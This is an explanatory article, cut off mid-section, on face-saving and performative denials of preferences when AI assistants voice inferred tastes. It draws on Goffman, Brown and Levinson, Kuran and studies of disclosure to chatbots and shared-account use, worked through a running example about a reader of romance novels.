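# Face-saving and performative denials of preferences in conversations with AI assistants

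## What is a face-saving denial, and how does it differ from a sincere one?

A face-saving denial is a statement in which someone disowns a taste, wish or value mainly to avoid embarrassment or loss of standing. People make these denials to one another every day, and they can now make them around AI assistants too, because many assistants track what their users seem to like and act on it, sometimes saying so openly.

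Suppose Dana often asks an assistant for romance novels. When she has friends over for dinner, one of them asks the assistant on the kitchen speaker for holiday reading ideas. It suggests a new romance and adds that Dana would probably enjoy it. Dana says, "I don't read that stuff."

Dana's one flat sentence conflicts with months of requests. It is literally about what she reads, but everyone at the table hears it as an avowal, a first-person statement of her own mental state, that she doesn't like these books. Whether the assistant should believe it depends on what kind of denial it is, which can't be determined from the words alone.

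### Where the assistant's guess comes from

An inferred preference is a like, want or value that an assistant attributes to a user who never stated it, based on the user's behaviour or past conversations. Some of the evidence comes from old chats that the assistant can search or reread. Many assistants also have a stored memory of short notes, such as "enjoys historical romance", that a model writes after one conversation and reads in the next. Assistants can also draw on a user's choices, such as which of five suggested titles Dana asked to hear more about and which author she came back for.

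The economist Timur Kuran's *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) distinguishes two readings of the claim that people's actions reveal their preferences. Someone who joins a riot against the government shows that they would rather riot than not, which is true but tells us very little. They may not want a change of government, and may have joined only because they thought it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Dana's requests likewise show that she wanted to ask for those books on those days. She may have been choosing them for her mother, or for a book club whose taste she dislikes. So the assistant's guess about her preferences is open to doubt even before she responds to it.

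### What the sentence could be

At least six readings are available.

- A true report. Dana doesn't read romance. Her mother does, three a week, and Dana orders them.
- A mistaken report. Dana thinks of herself as a reader of literary fiction and has honestly lost count of the other books she finished over the winter.
- A face-saving move. She reads them, knows it, and doesn't want these friends to know it.
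- The refusal of a label. She reads the books but won't be "a romance reader", a description that carries some stigma in her circle. "I'm not a feminist, but ..." often works the same way: the speaker keeps the opinions and hands back the name.
- A resolution to change. "I don't read that stuff" can mean "I have stopped", or "I am stopping now", much as people say "I don't smoke" on the second day.
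- An instruction. Dana is telling the assistant not to bring this up here. She would be annoyed if the suggestions stopped coming to her phone.

Several of these can be true of the same sentence, and Dana might not be able to say afterwards which she meant. It is also unclear what "that stuff" covers. If the assistant offered a romance about a billionaire and Dana reads only Regency romances, her denial could be accurate about that book but misleading about romance in general.

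### Whether it is true, and whom it is for

People who argue over a denial like Dana's tend to confuse whether it is true with whether she makes it for an audience. The audience is anyone she expects to hear or read the words, such as her friends, someone scrolling through the history later, or even the assistant. Every remark has some hearer, so a denial counts as made for an audience only when Dana is mainly trying to affect what the hearer thinks of her, rather than to inform them. These are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

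| | Mainly to manage what others think of her | Mainly to inform the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True | The books were for her mother. Her friends have been laughing at romance all evening, and she says it loudly so that nobody gets the wrong idea. | The books were for her mother. Alone with the assistant, she says it so that the next suggestions will be thrillers. |
| False | She reads two a month and doesn't want her friends to find out. | Alone, and wanting better suggestions, she says it and believes it, having forgotten last winter's reading. |

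A true denial made for show is the easiest kind to overlook. A listener who notices that Dana is performing a little learns something about her motive but not much about what she reads, because people with nothing to hide also protest when someone says they have an embarrassing taste. How much the performance should change the assistant's estimate is a question of probabilities. Resolutions and instructions don't fit well in the table because they aren't true or false in the way a report is.

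A denial can therefore be both sincere and performative. A sincere denial states what the speaker believes about their own preference, even if that belief is wrong, so Dana's forgetful denial is sincere but false. The opposite of a sincere denial is a lie. A performative denial is made mainly for its effect on an audience, and Dana's loud, accurate denial is both performative and sincere. A face-saving denial is a performative denial meant to avoid embarrassment or loss of standing.

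### Two meanings of "performative"

The word "performative" has two current meanings that are nearly opposite. The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced it in *How to Do Things with Words* for utterances that carry out an action. Someone who says "I do" before the registrar is getting married, not describing a marriage. Promising and naming a ship work the same way.

Merriam-Webster labels the everyday sense of *performative* as disapproving and defines it as made or done for show, for instance to bolster one's own image. The Spectator's *Mind your language* column looked at 100 newspaper articles containing the word and reported that all of them used it to mean play-acting. An article in the Independent described some insincere apologies as merely "performative utterances", although for Austin, saying "I apologise" is how one makes the apology. The Hedgehog Review (2021) likewise complained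 that performative speech in the proper sense is the opposite of phony speech.

Austin's sense of "performative" can't sort Dana's possible denials into kinds. *John Austin on performative utterances* includes his eventual conclusion that stating something is itself performing an act, which makes an honest report and a lie both acts. Still, some readings of Dana's sentence are close to his original cases. If she is telling the assistant to drop the subject, saying the sentence gives that instruction, and there is nothing further to check. If she is swearing off romance, the sentence is something like a vow. A face-saving denial is different because saying "I don't read that stuff" can't make it true, and can at most get the other people at the table to carry on as though it were.

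Here, "performative denial" draws a little on each sense. It means any denial made mainly to do something before an audience, such as protecting an image or refusing a label. The term is not meant as an insult, since such a denial may be true and the person making it need not be a phony.

### Face and face-work

The idea of saving face came into English from Chinese in the nineteenth century, and the sociologist Erving Goffman later developed a theory of it. In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1967) begins with a person's "line", the pattern of words and behaviour through which they express a view of the situation and of the people in it, including themselves. Face is the positive social value that a person claims through the line others take them to be following. Suppose Dana's line at dinner is that she is the friend who reads serious novels and tells everyone else which ones to skip. Her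 face depends on the others going along with this, and on evidence from what Goffman calls "impersonal agencies in the situation". The phrase dates from the 1950s, but it also fits a talking kitchen speaker.

A person is in wrong face when information comes out that nobody can fit into the line, even with effort. The assistant's suggestion could put Dana in that position. Goffman also observed that to keep face now, a person must have avoided doing things in the past that would be hard to face up to later. An assistant with a long memory can make this harder, because it can bring up past acts that no one else at the table witnessed.

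Face-work is whatever people do to keep their conduct consistent with their face. Much of it is avoidance, such as steering off a topic or pretending not to have noticed something. Goffman describes four moves that people use to repair an incident too obvious to overlook. Someone calls attention to the problem (the challenge), someone makes an offering to put it right, the others accept the offering, and the forgiven person shows gratitude. Typical offerings present the event as meaningless, unintended, or a joke. Dana's denial is an offering of this type, though an unusual one, since she is repairing damage that the assistant did. It presents the suggestion as a machine's mistake. She could instead have blamed her sister, who uses the same speaker, or laughed and said that of course she reads them, they're wonderful. The second reply would match Goffman's example of a person who reveals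 some incapacity and promptly claims it as part of who they are.

Goffman thought that people are obliged to protect each other's faces, and that in ordinary talk everyone therefore lets everyone else's line stand. He called this a "working" acceptance rather than a real one, because it rests on a willingness to give lip service to judgments one doesn't share. So her friends' failure to contradict Dana is weak evidence that they believed her. They may all have seen the paperbacks on the stairs. Dana has the same obligation to them, and "that stuff" is a little unkind to any friend who reads romances.

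According to Goffman, face-saving practices become habits, whether or not people know their full effect, and spontaneous expressions of feeling often fit the ritual better than planned ones. Dana may well have denied it before she had thought anything, rather than as a calculated move. Goffman also compared studying face-saving to learning the traffic rules, which reveals the code people follow on the road but not where they are going or why. Similarly, an assistant that correctly recognises Dana's denial as face-work learns that she was following a social rule at dinner, but not what she likes to read.

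### How threatening was the suggestion?

Goffman offered no measure of how badly a given remark threatens face. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson tried to supply one. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, divide face into two wants. Positive face is the want to be liked and approved of. Negative face is the want to be left free to act, without others imposing. A remark that cuts against either is a face-threatening act, and they estimate its weight with a simple sum:

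W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in that culture. As W rises, the speaker has more reason to soften the remark. The mildest remarks can be made bluntly, while more serious ones call for friendliness, then deference, then only a hint, and the most serious are best left unsaid.

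The assistant's suggestion can be scored with invented values from 1 to 5 for each term. In private, the total is 4, because Dana talks to the assistant daily (D = 1), can overrule it or switch it off (P = 2), and hardly minds a book tip (R = 1). At dinner, D and P stay the same because they describe only the assistant and Dana. If the remark is much worse there, R has to account for the whole difference. Raising R to 5, for example, gives a total of 8. The sum has no term for the friends, which is a gap in cases like this one, where the people who make the remark dangerous are neither its speaker nor the person it is about.

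Driscoll (2007), in *What's in an FTA?*, defends the general concept but drops the sum. He makes severity depend on how much a remark changes someone's face and how salient face is at that moment, and he infers both from the participants' reactions. *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited* (2017) tested the three factors on people with American, East Asian and Latin American backgrounds. The gravity of the imposition (R) had a statistically significant effect on how the American and Latin American participants judged the weight of an act, but not on how the East Asian participants did. The East Asian result casts doubt on the calculation above, which depended entirely on R.

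Driscoll's two factors fit Dana's case better. Murmuring the same title to her alone changes nobody's picture of her, but announcing it to people who have spent an hour making fun of airport fiction changes their picture a good deal, at a time when everyone is thinking about taste. Brown and Levinson's sum is probably best used as a list of things to consider before speaking.

### What the denial buys and what it costs

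If face explains why Dana is tempted to deny her taste, Kuran's work on preference falsification is about when people give in to that temptation. Kuran (1987), in *Chameleon voters and public choice*, modelled people who must back a policy in an open vote while pressure groups watch. Each has a private preference, the one they would express in a secret ballot, and misstates it when they gain more than they lose by doing so. His later book, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference. Of the four cases in the table above, only the false denial Dana makes for her friends qualifies. Silence wouldn't qualify either, because if she had just changed the subject, she would have hidden her taste without misstating it.

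Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a paper on why revolutions take everyone by surprise, writes the choice as a sum. Let x be someone's private preference and y the preference they declare, both between 0 and 1. They choose the y that makes this largest:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R (unrelated to Brown and Levinson's R) is reputational utility, what a person gains or loses by being known to favour y. N is the utility of integrity, and it grows as y gets closer to x. Falsifying moves y away from x and so lowers N, most of all for people with strong private views. Kuran deliberately leaves out what the person would gain from the policy itself, because one voice among thousands hardly affects which policy wins.

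In his 1995 book, Kuran uses three payoffs: intrinsic utility (what the person gets from the outcome), reputational utility, and expressive utility, which takes the place of integrity. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, explains them on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a man's intrinsic and expressive utility are both highest at 30, but declaring 70 would be best for his reputation. He will declare 30 if he cares little about reputation, or 70 if he thinks he can't affect the outcome and doesn't much mind misstating his view. More likely, he will declare something in between.

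Unlike one voter among thousands, Dana may be the only person whose answer affects what the assistant suggests next, so the calculation has to include the intrinsic payoff again. The numbers below are made up, on the assumption that she really does enjoy the books.

| What Dana says | Intrinsic | Reputational | Expressive | Total at dinner | Total if reputation counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
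| "Yes, I love those." | 2 | −6 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| "Now and then, on planes." | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "I don't read that stuff." | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −3 |

At dinner, denying her preference ranks slightly above her other options. When her reputation isn't at stake, it ranks far below them, although her taste is the same.

Small changes can alter which reply is best. Suppose Dana knows that the assistant takes every denial literally and will never suggest a romance again. The intrinsic payoff of denying might fall from −1 to −4, which lowers its total to −2 and makes the half-admission about planes her best reply. How an assistant treats denials can therefore affect which denials it receives. Or suppose that two of the friends have just confessed to reading romance themselves. The reputational payoff of owning up might then rise from −6 to −1, for a total of 4, and the denial becomes much less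 appealing. Rasmusen gives a sharper example, in which someone whose own ideal is 20 might publicly support 0 while average opinion is 59, then switch to 100 when it reaches 60. Anyone who saw only the public declarations would think that the person's own view had changed.

The expressive column is the least secure. Rasmusen points out that many people don't care at all about expressing themselves, and that those who do may care more about standing out than being accurate. He also asks whether other people care about our actual preferences or only the ones we declare. Goffman's "working" acceptance suggests that at a dinner party the declaration is often enough.

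A deeper objection concerns the word "falsification". In a review of *Private Truths, Public Lies* in The New Republic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that the private preference is always the true one. Society shapes private attitudes too, through families and neighbours. A racist who is ashamed of his racism may say in public what he really thinks is right. People also have preferences about their preferences, as when someone dislikes opera but wishes they liked it. Dana might enjoy reading romance at midnight and still, on reflection, want to be someone who reads other things. Her denial at dinner would then express a wish she actually has, and it isn't obvious that her midnight reading shows who she is any better than the denial does. The payoff table can't show this, because it takes her taste as given and covers only what she will say about it.

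The last column of that table also rests on the assumption that Dana's reputation stops mattering once her friends have gone home. This is true only if she doesn't care how she looks to the assistant.

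## Do people save face in front of an AI when nobody else is there?

People do save face in front of an AI, but apparently much less than in front of a person. When they believe they are dealing only with a machine, they tend to worry less about how they come across, and they admit more embarrassing things. The worry doesn't disappear, though, and it may grow when the machine seems more like a person.

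Most of the research measures how much people disclose or how readily they lie. Very little measures how often people say no when a machine tells them what they seem to like. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about a case where Dana is alone in her kitchen, the smart speaker suggests another romance novel, and she still says "I don't read that stuff".

### Computers as interviewers

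In surveys, answers to embarrassing questions depend on how the questions are asked. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, concluded that misreporting on topics such as illicit drug use and abortion is common and depends largely on the situation. In seven studies of drug use covered by the review, reported use was higher by a median factor of 1.3 when respondents filled in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer, according to the summary in Gnambs and Kaspar's *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (2014). At that rate, if 10% of a group would admit to an interviewer that they had used a drug, about 13% would admit it on a form.

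Gnambs and Kaspar compared computer and paper surveys that people fill in by themselves, pooling 460 effect sizes from experiments with 125,672 people in total. Respondents admitted to more undesirable behaviour on a computer, and the difference was largest for the most sensitive behaviours and for people who took the survey individually rather than in a group.

A higher rate of admissions doesn't necessarily mean that people are answering more accurately. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, which compares telephone interviews, automated phone calls and web forms, notes that most studies of this type have no records to check the answers against. When answers can be checked, people often turn out to be holding back still. Gnambs and Kaspar cite surveys in which the share of people who said they smoked was up to 9 percentage points below the share indicated by biological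 tests.

These surveys used forms, so they can't show whether people treat a talking machine as an audience. A 2014 experiment by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reported in *It's Only a Computer*, came closer to testing this. The researchers recruited 239 adults for a health-screening interview with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who asked questions such as how easily they slept. They told some participants that the interviewer was an AI, and told the others that it was a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether a person or a program was really in control. After they excluded some participants, including everyone who didn't believe what they had been told, 154 remained, 77 in each belief group.

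Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of making a bad impression (total score 16.54, against 18.61). They also scored lower on a questionnaire measure of impression management (56.29 against 59.76). Whether a person or a computer was actually in control made no difference to either score.

Gratch and colleagues give the effect on fear as d = 0.75, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. This seems to be a mistake, because their means and test statistic imply a d of about 0.4. They give the effect on impression management as 0.37, which is similar to the recalculated effect on fear. A journal paper led by Lucas seems to report the same experiment. Hatmaker writes in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that Lucas's study also began with 239 adults, so the two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence.

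The experiment also had no group without an interviewer, so although it shows that a hidden human watcher makes people more self-conscious, it doesn't rule out that the animated interviewer does too. Gratch and colleagues suspected that a virtual human prompts more impression management than a plain form would. They cite work by Vardoulakis, relevant to assistants that people use every day for years, in which patients' answers to a virtual human became more socially desirable over time, while answers to a text-based system became less so.

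The questionnaire had a separate scale for self-deception, and scores on it didn't differ significantly between the groups. So if Dana has lost count of last winter's romances, or can't reconcile them with how she sees herself, being alone with a machine may not make her answer more accurate.

### Does a chatbot feel like someone who could judge you?

Recent studies ask people this more directly. In *No one is watching* (2026), Espartel, Rohden and Araújo had 196 people in Britain imagine that an online shop's chat service had mistakenly given them an extra £200 off a laptop. Participants then rated statements about how anxious they would be about making a bad impression on the agent, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.16 when the agent was an employee named Alex and 1.65 when it was a chatbot.

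The researchers also tried to raise the chatbot's score by asking half of the participants, before the scenario, to write about a time when they had worried about being judged. This didn't help, and the chatbot's average in that group was 1.41. Espartel and colleagues conclude that feeling judged depends on whether people think the agent can judge, and that reminding them what judgement feels like doesn't change this. Their chatbot was a plain text service with no human-like features, so a warmer or more talkative assistant could score higher.

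*The influence of communicating agent on users' willingness to interact* (Zhou and Li, 2024) reports three experiments on marketing chats. People were more willing to interact with a chatbot than with a human agent because they were less concerned about self-presentation. The difference was greater when the conversation involved sensitive information, and among people who generally worry about how others see them. Zhou and Li connect this to *mianzi*, the Chinese idea of standing in the eyes of others, which is close to Goffman's notion of face.

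A small experiment appears to show the opposite. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were bots.

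Both sets of results can be right. Warren-Smith and colleagues asked about work, health, social life and personal goals, and measured disclosure mainly by the number of words. On topics like these, people may hold back because they can't be bothered to explain themselves to a machine, and a human name gives them a reason to make the effort. On an embarrassing topic, they are more likely to hold back because they are afraid, and a human name could make them hold back more. With 22 participants, though, the result may not replicate.

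In *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a short review of research on conversational interfaces, Cox (2025) acknowledges that findings on human-like features conflict. One study in the review found that people were more likely to disclose something shameful to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. Cox also lists precise recall of a user's earlier remarks among the features that may make people feel judged. In Cox's own research, one user of a chatbot with no memory between sessions compared it to writing a journal.

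Memory is therefore an important difference between Dana's assistant and the older computers. Gratch and colleagues quote a 1996 explanation that people are candid with computerised forms because their answers seem to "disappear" into the machine. But Dana's assistant has just mentioned her requests for romance novels, so the remark that prompts her denial also reminds her that the assistant keeps a record.

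### Why people both confess and cheat more

Even if people feel less judged by machines, in some respects they are less honest with them than with other people. In a pilot study by Espartel and colleagues, a traveller had lost luggage worth £500 and could claim up to £1,500 without proof. On average, participants guessed that the traveller would claim £726 from a human employee and £807 from an AI. In a further experiment, 128 people considered the laptop scenario. They rated their intention to keep the extra discount at 5.41 out of 7 if a chatbot had made the mistake, and 4.74 if Alex had. Differences in how judged they felt statistically accounted for the gap.

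The evidence is weaker on what people would do than on how they feel. These studies all used imagined situations, and when Espartel and colleagues made participants choose between keeping the money and reporting the error, the choice didn't differ significantly between the chatbot and Alex. Other researchers also explain the cheating differently. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) attribute it to people expecting to feel less guilt. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters*, which includes a field study, found more misconduct towards AI agents cast as servants than towards those cast as partners, and suggests that people find it easier to excuse themselves in advance when the AI is a servant.

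Losing the fear of judgement can make people both more candid and more willing to cheat. That fear makes them reluctant to admit embarrassing truths or tell profitable lies, because the listener may think badly of them. Without it, a patient who wants help with a drinking problem says more about it, while a customer who wants £200 is less open about the discount.

Face-saving lies are a special case because the liar gains the listener's good opinion. They depend on anticipatory face loss, the loss of standing a person expects if the truth comes out. If Dana doesn't think the assistant forms opinions of her, she has no face-saving reason to make a false denial. So the finding that people cheat chatbots more readily probably implies that they tell chatbots fewer face-saving lies, not more.

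The invented payoffs for Dana's three possible replies at dinner show how much she would have to care what the assistant thinks to save face in front of it. The table below keeps those payoffs but multiplies the reputational part by a weight, from 0 (she doesn't care what the listener thinks) to 1 (she cares as much as she does with her friends).

| Weight on reputation | "Yes, I love those." | "Now and then, on planes." | "I don't read that stuff." |
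|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The weight of 0.3 is a rough guess based on ratings that Espartel and colleagues collected, in which the chatbot scored 0.65 above the bottom of the scale and the human employee 2.16 (0.65 / 2.16 ≈ 0.3). At that weight, Dana's best reply is still to admit that she loves the books. She switches to the half-admission about planes only when the weight passes 0.75, and to denial at about 0.83. So she can care somewhat about how she looks to the assistant and still have too little reason to lie. The threshold would be lower for a more stigmatised taste. For example, if both the open admission and the half-admission did three times as much damage to her reputation, denial would become the best reply once the weight passed 0.5.

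Even alone, Dana might deny her taste for reasons other than impressing the assistant. She might expect her sister to scroll through the history on their shared account, or she might not want to think of herself as someone who reads romance.

### Misreporting with little to gain

People also misdescribe their preferences when they have no obvious reason to. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an AI to draft their emails. They had GPT-5 write 16 scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who regularly handle work email each saw 15 pairs and chose the email in each pair that they would rather have help with.

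Effort predicted the choices best. A scenario's effort level had a correlation of about 0.6 with how strongly people preferred help with it, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first on average. A simple rule that weighted the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, slightly fewer than a rule that weighted them equally (58.9%). A rule weighted by the observed pattern predicted 61.3%.

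Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Participants were wrong about urgency, but they ranked effort almost level with it, giving urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18.

Lai and colleagues offer two explanations, memory and impression management, and suggest that they work in sequence. Urgent emails are stressful and easy to recall, so they come to mind when someone asks what mattered. Impression management then shapes the answer, because "I need help with time-sensitive emails" sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking. Their data can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

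As evidence for the memory explanation, the paper reports that 20.3% of the reasons people gave while choosing mentioned urgency, compared with 66% of their later reflections. But the later answers also covered more themes, averaging 2.82 each instead of 1.03, so urgency's share of all themes mentioned rose only from about 20% to 23%. As evidence for impression management, the paper reports that people who were uncomfortable with AI misjudged their own priorities most, perhaps because they felt more need to justify wanting help. But it also suggests that discomfort could make urgent emails more memorable, so this pattern fits both explanations.

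An experiment could separate the effects of impression management and memory by changing one thing at a time. Researchers might promise half of the participants that nobody will connect the rankings with their names, which should reduce impression management without affecting memory. They could also show half of the participants a list of their own choices before asking for the rankings, which would help memory.

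Dana could be honestly mistaken in a similar way. But the participants were explaining why they wanted help, not denying that they wanted it, and nobody had told them what their choices suggested. If they were trying to make a good impression, it was probably for the researchers who would read the survey, not for the AI.

### Denying a taste to a machine that seems to know

Dana's assistant has already seen the requests. Psychologists have studied people in a similar position with a trick called the bogus pipeline, which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described in 1971. The experimenter attaches someone to an impressive machine and falsely claims that it can read their attitudes from tiny muscle responses. To make this convincing, the experimenter has the machine "detect" a few opinions from a questionnaire that the person filled out earlier and doesn't know the experimenter has seen. The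 person then has to predict what the machine will show about their attitude to something sensitive.

People who believe a machine can detect their lies tend to admit to more unflattering attitudes. In an early experiment by Sigall and Richard Page, white American students described Black Americans less favourably when they thought the machine was checking their answers. The usual explanation is that a lie can't protect someone's image if the machine will expose it, and being caught lying would embarrass them further.

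By that reasoning, people should make fewer false denials to an assistant they believe has good evidence. If Dana remembers that the assistant has a list of forty romances she asked about, "I don't read that stuff" isn't likely to fool it. An experiment by Espartel and colleagues with 241 people points in a similar direction. They told some participants that the shop audited its discounts and would find the error. The link between feeling unjudged and keeping the money was strongest among people who expected no detection and cared little about being moral. These results need some caution because the standard deviations given for people's intentions are too large for the 7-point scale the paper describes.

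The bogus pipeline differs from Dana's case in three ways. People attached to the machine expect a human experimenter to see the reading, so they have a human audience. They also answer before the machine shows its reading, whereas Dana answers after the assistant has stated its conclusion, when she can no longer hide her taste. She can still dispute what the evidence means, for example by saying that the books were for her mother. Finally, the trick works only on people who think the machine reads attitudes directly, and Dana knows that the assistant's only evidence is her requests.

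People who trust the machine more than their own memory may also make the opposite error and agree with it when it is wrong about their preferences. If the assistant very confidently told Dana that she loved horror, based on three novels she had ordered for a nephew, she might say "I suppose I do". Such agreement would reduce the number of denials and make the assistant look more accurate than it was.

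## What changes when other people can see or share the conversation?

When other people can see what they say to an assistant, many users avoid certain topics, word their requests more carefully, and delete some of them afterwards. If those people use the same account, the assistant may be guessing one person's tastes from what another person typed.

A user can have three kinds of human audience. People in the room hear the exchange as it happens. People in the same chat, such as a family group that includes an assistant, read each message and can reply. Later readers open the history, sometimes months after the conversation ends. The effect of Dana saying "I don't read that stuff" depends largely on how much of the evidence her audience has seen.

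| Audience | What they have usually seen | What a denial can do |
|---|---|---|
| People in the room | The assistant's suggestion | Pass the suggestion off as a machine's mistake |
| People in the same chat | Everything in the group, but not Dana's private chats | The same, unless she asked for romances in the group |
| Later readers | The requests themselves | Very little, unless someone else could have made the requests |

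Dana can be wrong about who her audience is. She may speak freely because she has forgotten that her sister can open the history, or speak guardedly on an account that nobody else looks at. The assistant can't observe who she expects to read the conversation, and a list of who has the password wouldn't show it.

### People in the room

The closest field study took place in August 2017 at a museum art exhibition, where visitors could question three text-based chatbots that played characters from Machado de Assis's novel *Dom Casmurro*. *O Efeito da Audiência na Interação com Chatbots em Espaços Físicos*, a short 2019 summary by Candello, Pinhanez and colleagues, describes interviews with 92 visitors and an analysis of about 5,000 questions. The researchers compared people who were alone with those watched by acquaintances or strangers.

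When acquaintances were watching, visitors were less likely to feel that the characters had answered them, and they reacted more often when a chatbot failed. Some used the artwork to talk to their companions. But when strangers were waiting in the queue, visitors more often reported that the characters were speaking to them, perhaps because the pressure made them concentrate.

*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on shared accounts, cites this research as evidence that people joke or show off to a chatbot when friends are nearby, stay formal in front of strangers, and are more direct when alone. The summary by Candello and colleagues supports a narrower claim. It mentions showing off only in connection with men's off-topic questions, and reports that men asked more about the book when strangers stood around the table.

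One of the museum results is relevant to Dana's dinner, where the assistant named her in front of people she knows. In general, visitors were more likely to react to a chatbot's failure if its reply mentioned them directly. But when they shared the experience with acquaintances, a direct mention tended to reduce the reaction. So having friends there might make Dana less likely to protest. The comparison is loose, though, because the chatbots knew nothing about the visitors and had no secrets to reveal.

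### Is the denial meant for the assistant?

When several people are talking, an assistant first has to work out whether a remark is addressed to it. If Dana says "I don't read that stuff," Dana could be giving the assistant feedback or talking to a friend.

Most assistants aren't built for shared conversations. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one person but end up involving several. They note that standard chat formats have a single "user" role for all human input. In group conversations, assistants misidentified speakers, replied to remarks people had made to each other, and merged the beliefs of several participants. An assistant that merges beliefs could record one member's denial as the opinion of the whole group.

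Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, tested how models decide whether someone is talking to them. They generated 40 conversations, each between two invented people who share a virtual room with an AI agent. Some remarks were clearly meant for either the agent or the other person. Another 320 were deliberately ambiguous, such as "What time does that place close?", although the researchers had assigned each one an addressee. The models had to either answer or stay silent.

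One of the three models often interrupted even when the addressee was obvious, so the researchers left it out of the main comparisons. The other two handled the clear remarks almost perfectly. On ambiguous remarks, Qwen3.6 was right 56% of the time without information about the speaker's gaze. With that information, its accuracy rose to 99.5% when the speaker faced the addressee, but fell from 55% to 9.2% when the speaker faced the wrong party. Warning the model that people sometimes look away from the person they are addressing helped only a little.

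The wording of these remarks contained almost no useful information, and four human annotators who saw only the text of 35 of them did no better than chance. A model that relied on the speaker's gaze was using the only clue it had, so the low score doesn't show that it ignored better evidence.

Still, the habit could mislead an assistant that can see the room. If Dana looks at her friends while telling the assistant to drop the subject, the assistant may conclude that she isn't talking to it. If she turns to the speaker and says loudly that she never reads romance, the assistant may treat this as feedback even though she is saying it for her friends to hear. The second case doesn't fit the test's design, because each remark in the test had one addressee, and a denial made for show can have both an addressee and an audience. The conversations were also synthetic, and Al-Ratrout and colleagues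 chose small open models that run on a single graphics card, so stronger models may do better.

### People who read the history later

A user who is alone with an assistant may still expect someone else to read the conversation. Song and colleagues surveyed 245 people in Korea who share accounts for services such as ChatGPT and Claude, then interviewed 36 people, 20 of whom came from the survey. Most respondents shared with people they knew, including family (45%), friends (26%) and coworkers (23%), while 8% shared with strangers. Accounts had 2.91 users on average, but about a fifth of respondents didn't know how many people were using theirs.

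The researchers sorted the arrangements into four types, according to whether the account's owner uses it and whether the members split the cost.

| | Members don't split the cost | Members split the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Owner uses the account | Owned-casual: someone pays and lets a friend or relative in | Owned-split: the owner and others, such as fellow students, divide the fee |
| Owner doesn't use it | Ownerless-casual: usually an employer pays for a team | Ownerless-split: an outside platform groups strangers together and collects the fees |

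The rules on these accounts were mostly unspoken. When survey respondents described them, privacy came up most often, in 57 of 91 coded remarks. Typical rules were to leave other people's chats alone and to delete your own sensitive questions. In one married couple who shared an account, one spouse said it was fine to look at their partner's chats, while the other said spouses should respect each other's privacy.

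Of the 36 interviewees, 30 admitted looking at other people's chats. Some were curious, and some wanted to keep an eye on a particular person, such as a younger sister. Others were checking whether the account was free or learning how to write better prompts, and a few had clicked by accident. Looking usually left no trace, so nobody could enforce the rule against it without looking at other people's chats themselves. One interviewee had told a co-user not to look, knew that they did anyway, and had given up trying to stop them.

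People who had looked at others' chats became more aware that others could look at theirs. They protected themselves in two ways, which Song and colleagues call censorship (before writing) and concealment (afterwards). As examples of censorship, one interviewee used more formal and polite language because the people sharing the account could see every word, and another considered asking ChatGPT to tell their fortune from their birthdate but didn't. To conceal their chats, people deleted or edited them. Some used temporary chats or opened a separate free account for private questions.

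Both strategies affect what an assistant can infer, although neither is a denial. If Dana deletes her romance requests, or makes them on another account, the remaining history may suggest that she reads only literary fiction. Her denial would then be consistent with that history.

Other users wrote messages that they wanted co-users to see. One polished the English in requests for conversation practice, knowing that others might read them. Another hoped that their chats would influence whoever read them. This kind of performance can make the earlier evidence of a preference misleading, rather than the later denial. Suppose Dana asks for help with Proust because she wants her sister to find the request, and the assistant concludes that she loves Proust. If she later says "I don't really like him", the denial is sincere.

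Occasionally a reader confronted the writer. During a fight with his girlfriend, one man asked the assistant whether she was the one at fault. She saw the question and asked him why he had put it that way. In another group, colleagues found a fortune-telling request, joked about it and mimicked it. Someone confronted or mocked like this might plausibly say that they hadn't meant it, or that somebody else had typed it.

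### Why strangers can be the safer audience

Some people preferred to share with strangers. One interviewee turned down a friend's proposal that four of them share an account because they became self-conscious, "almost shy", around close friends. Another found it easier to share with an acquaintance of their brother's than with the brother himself.

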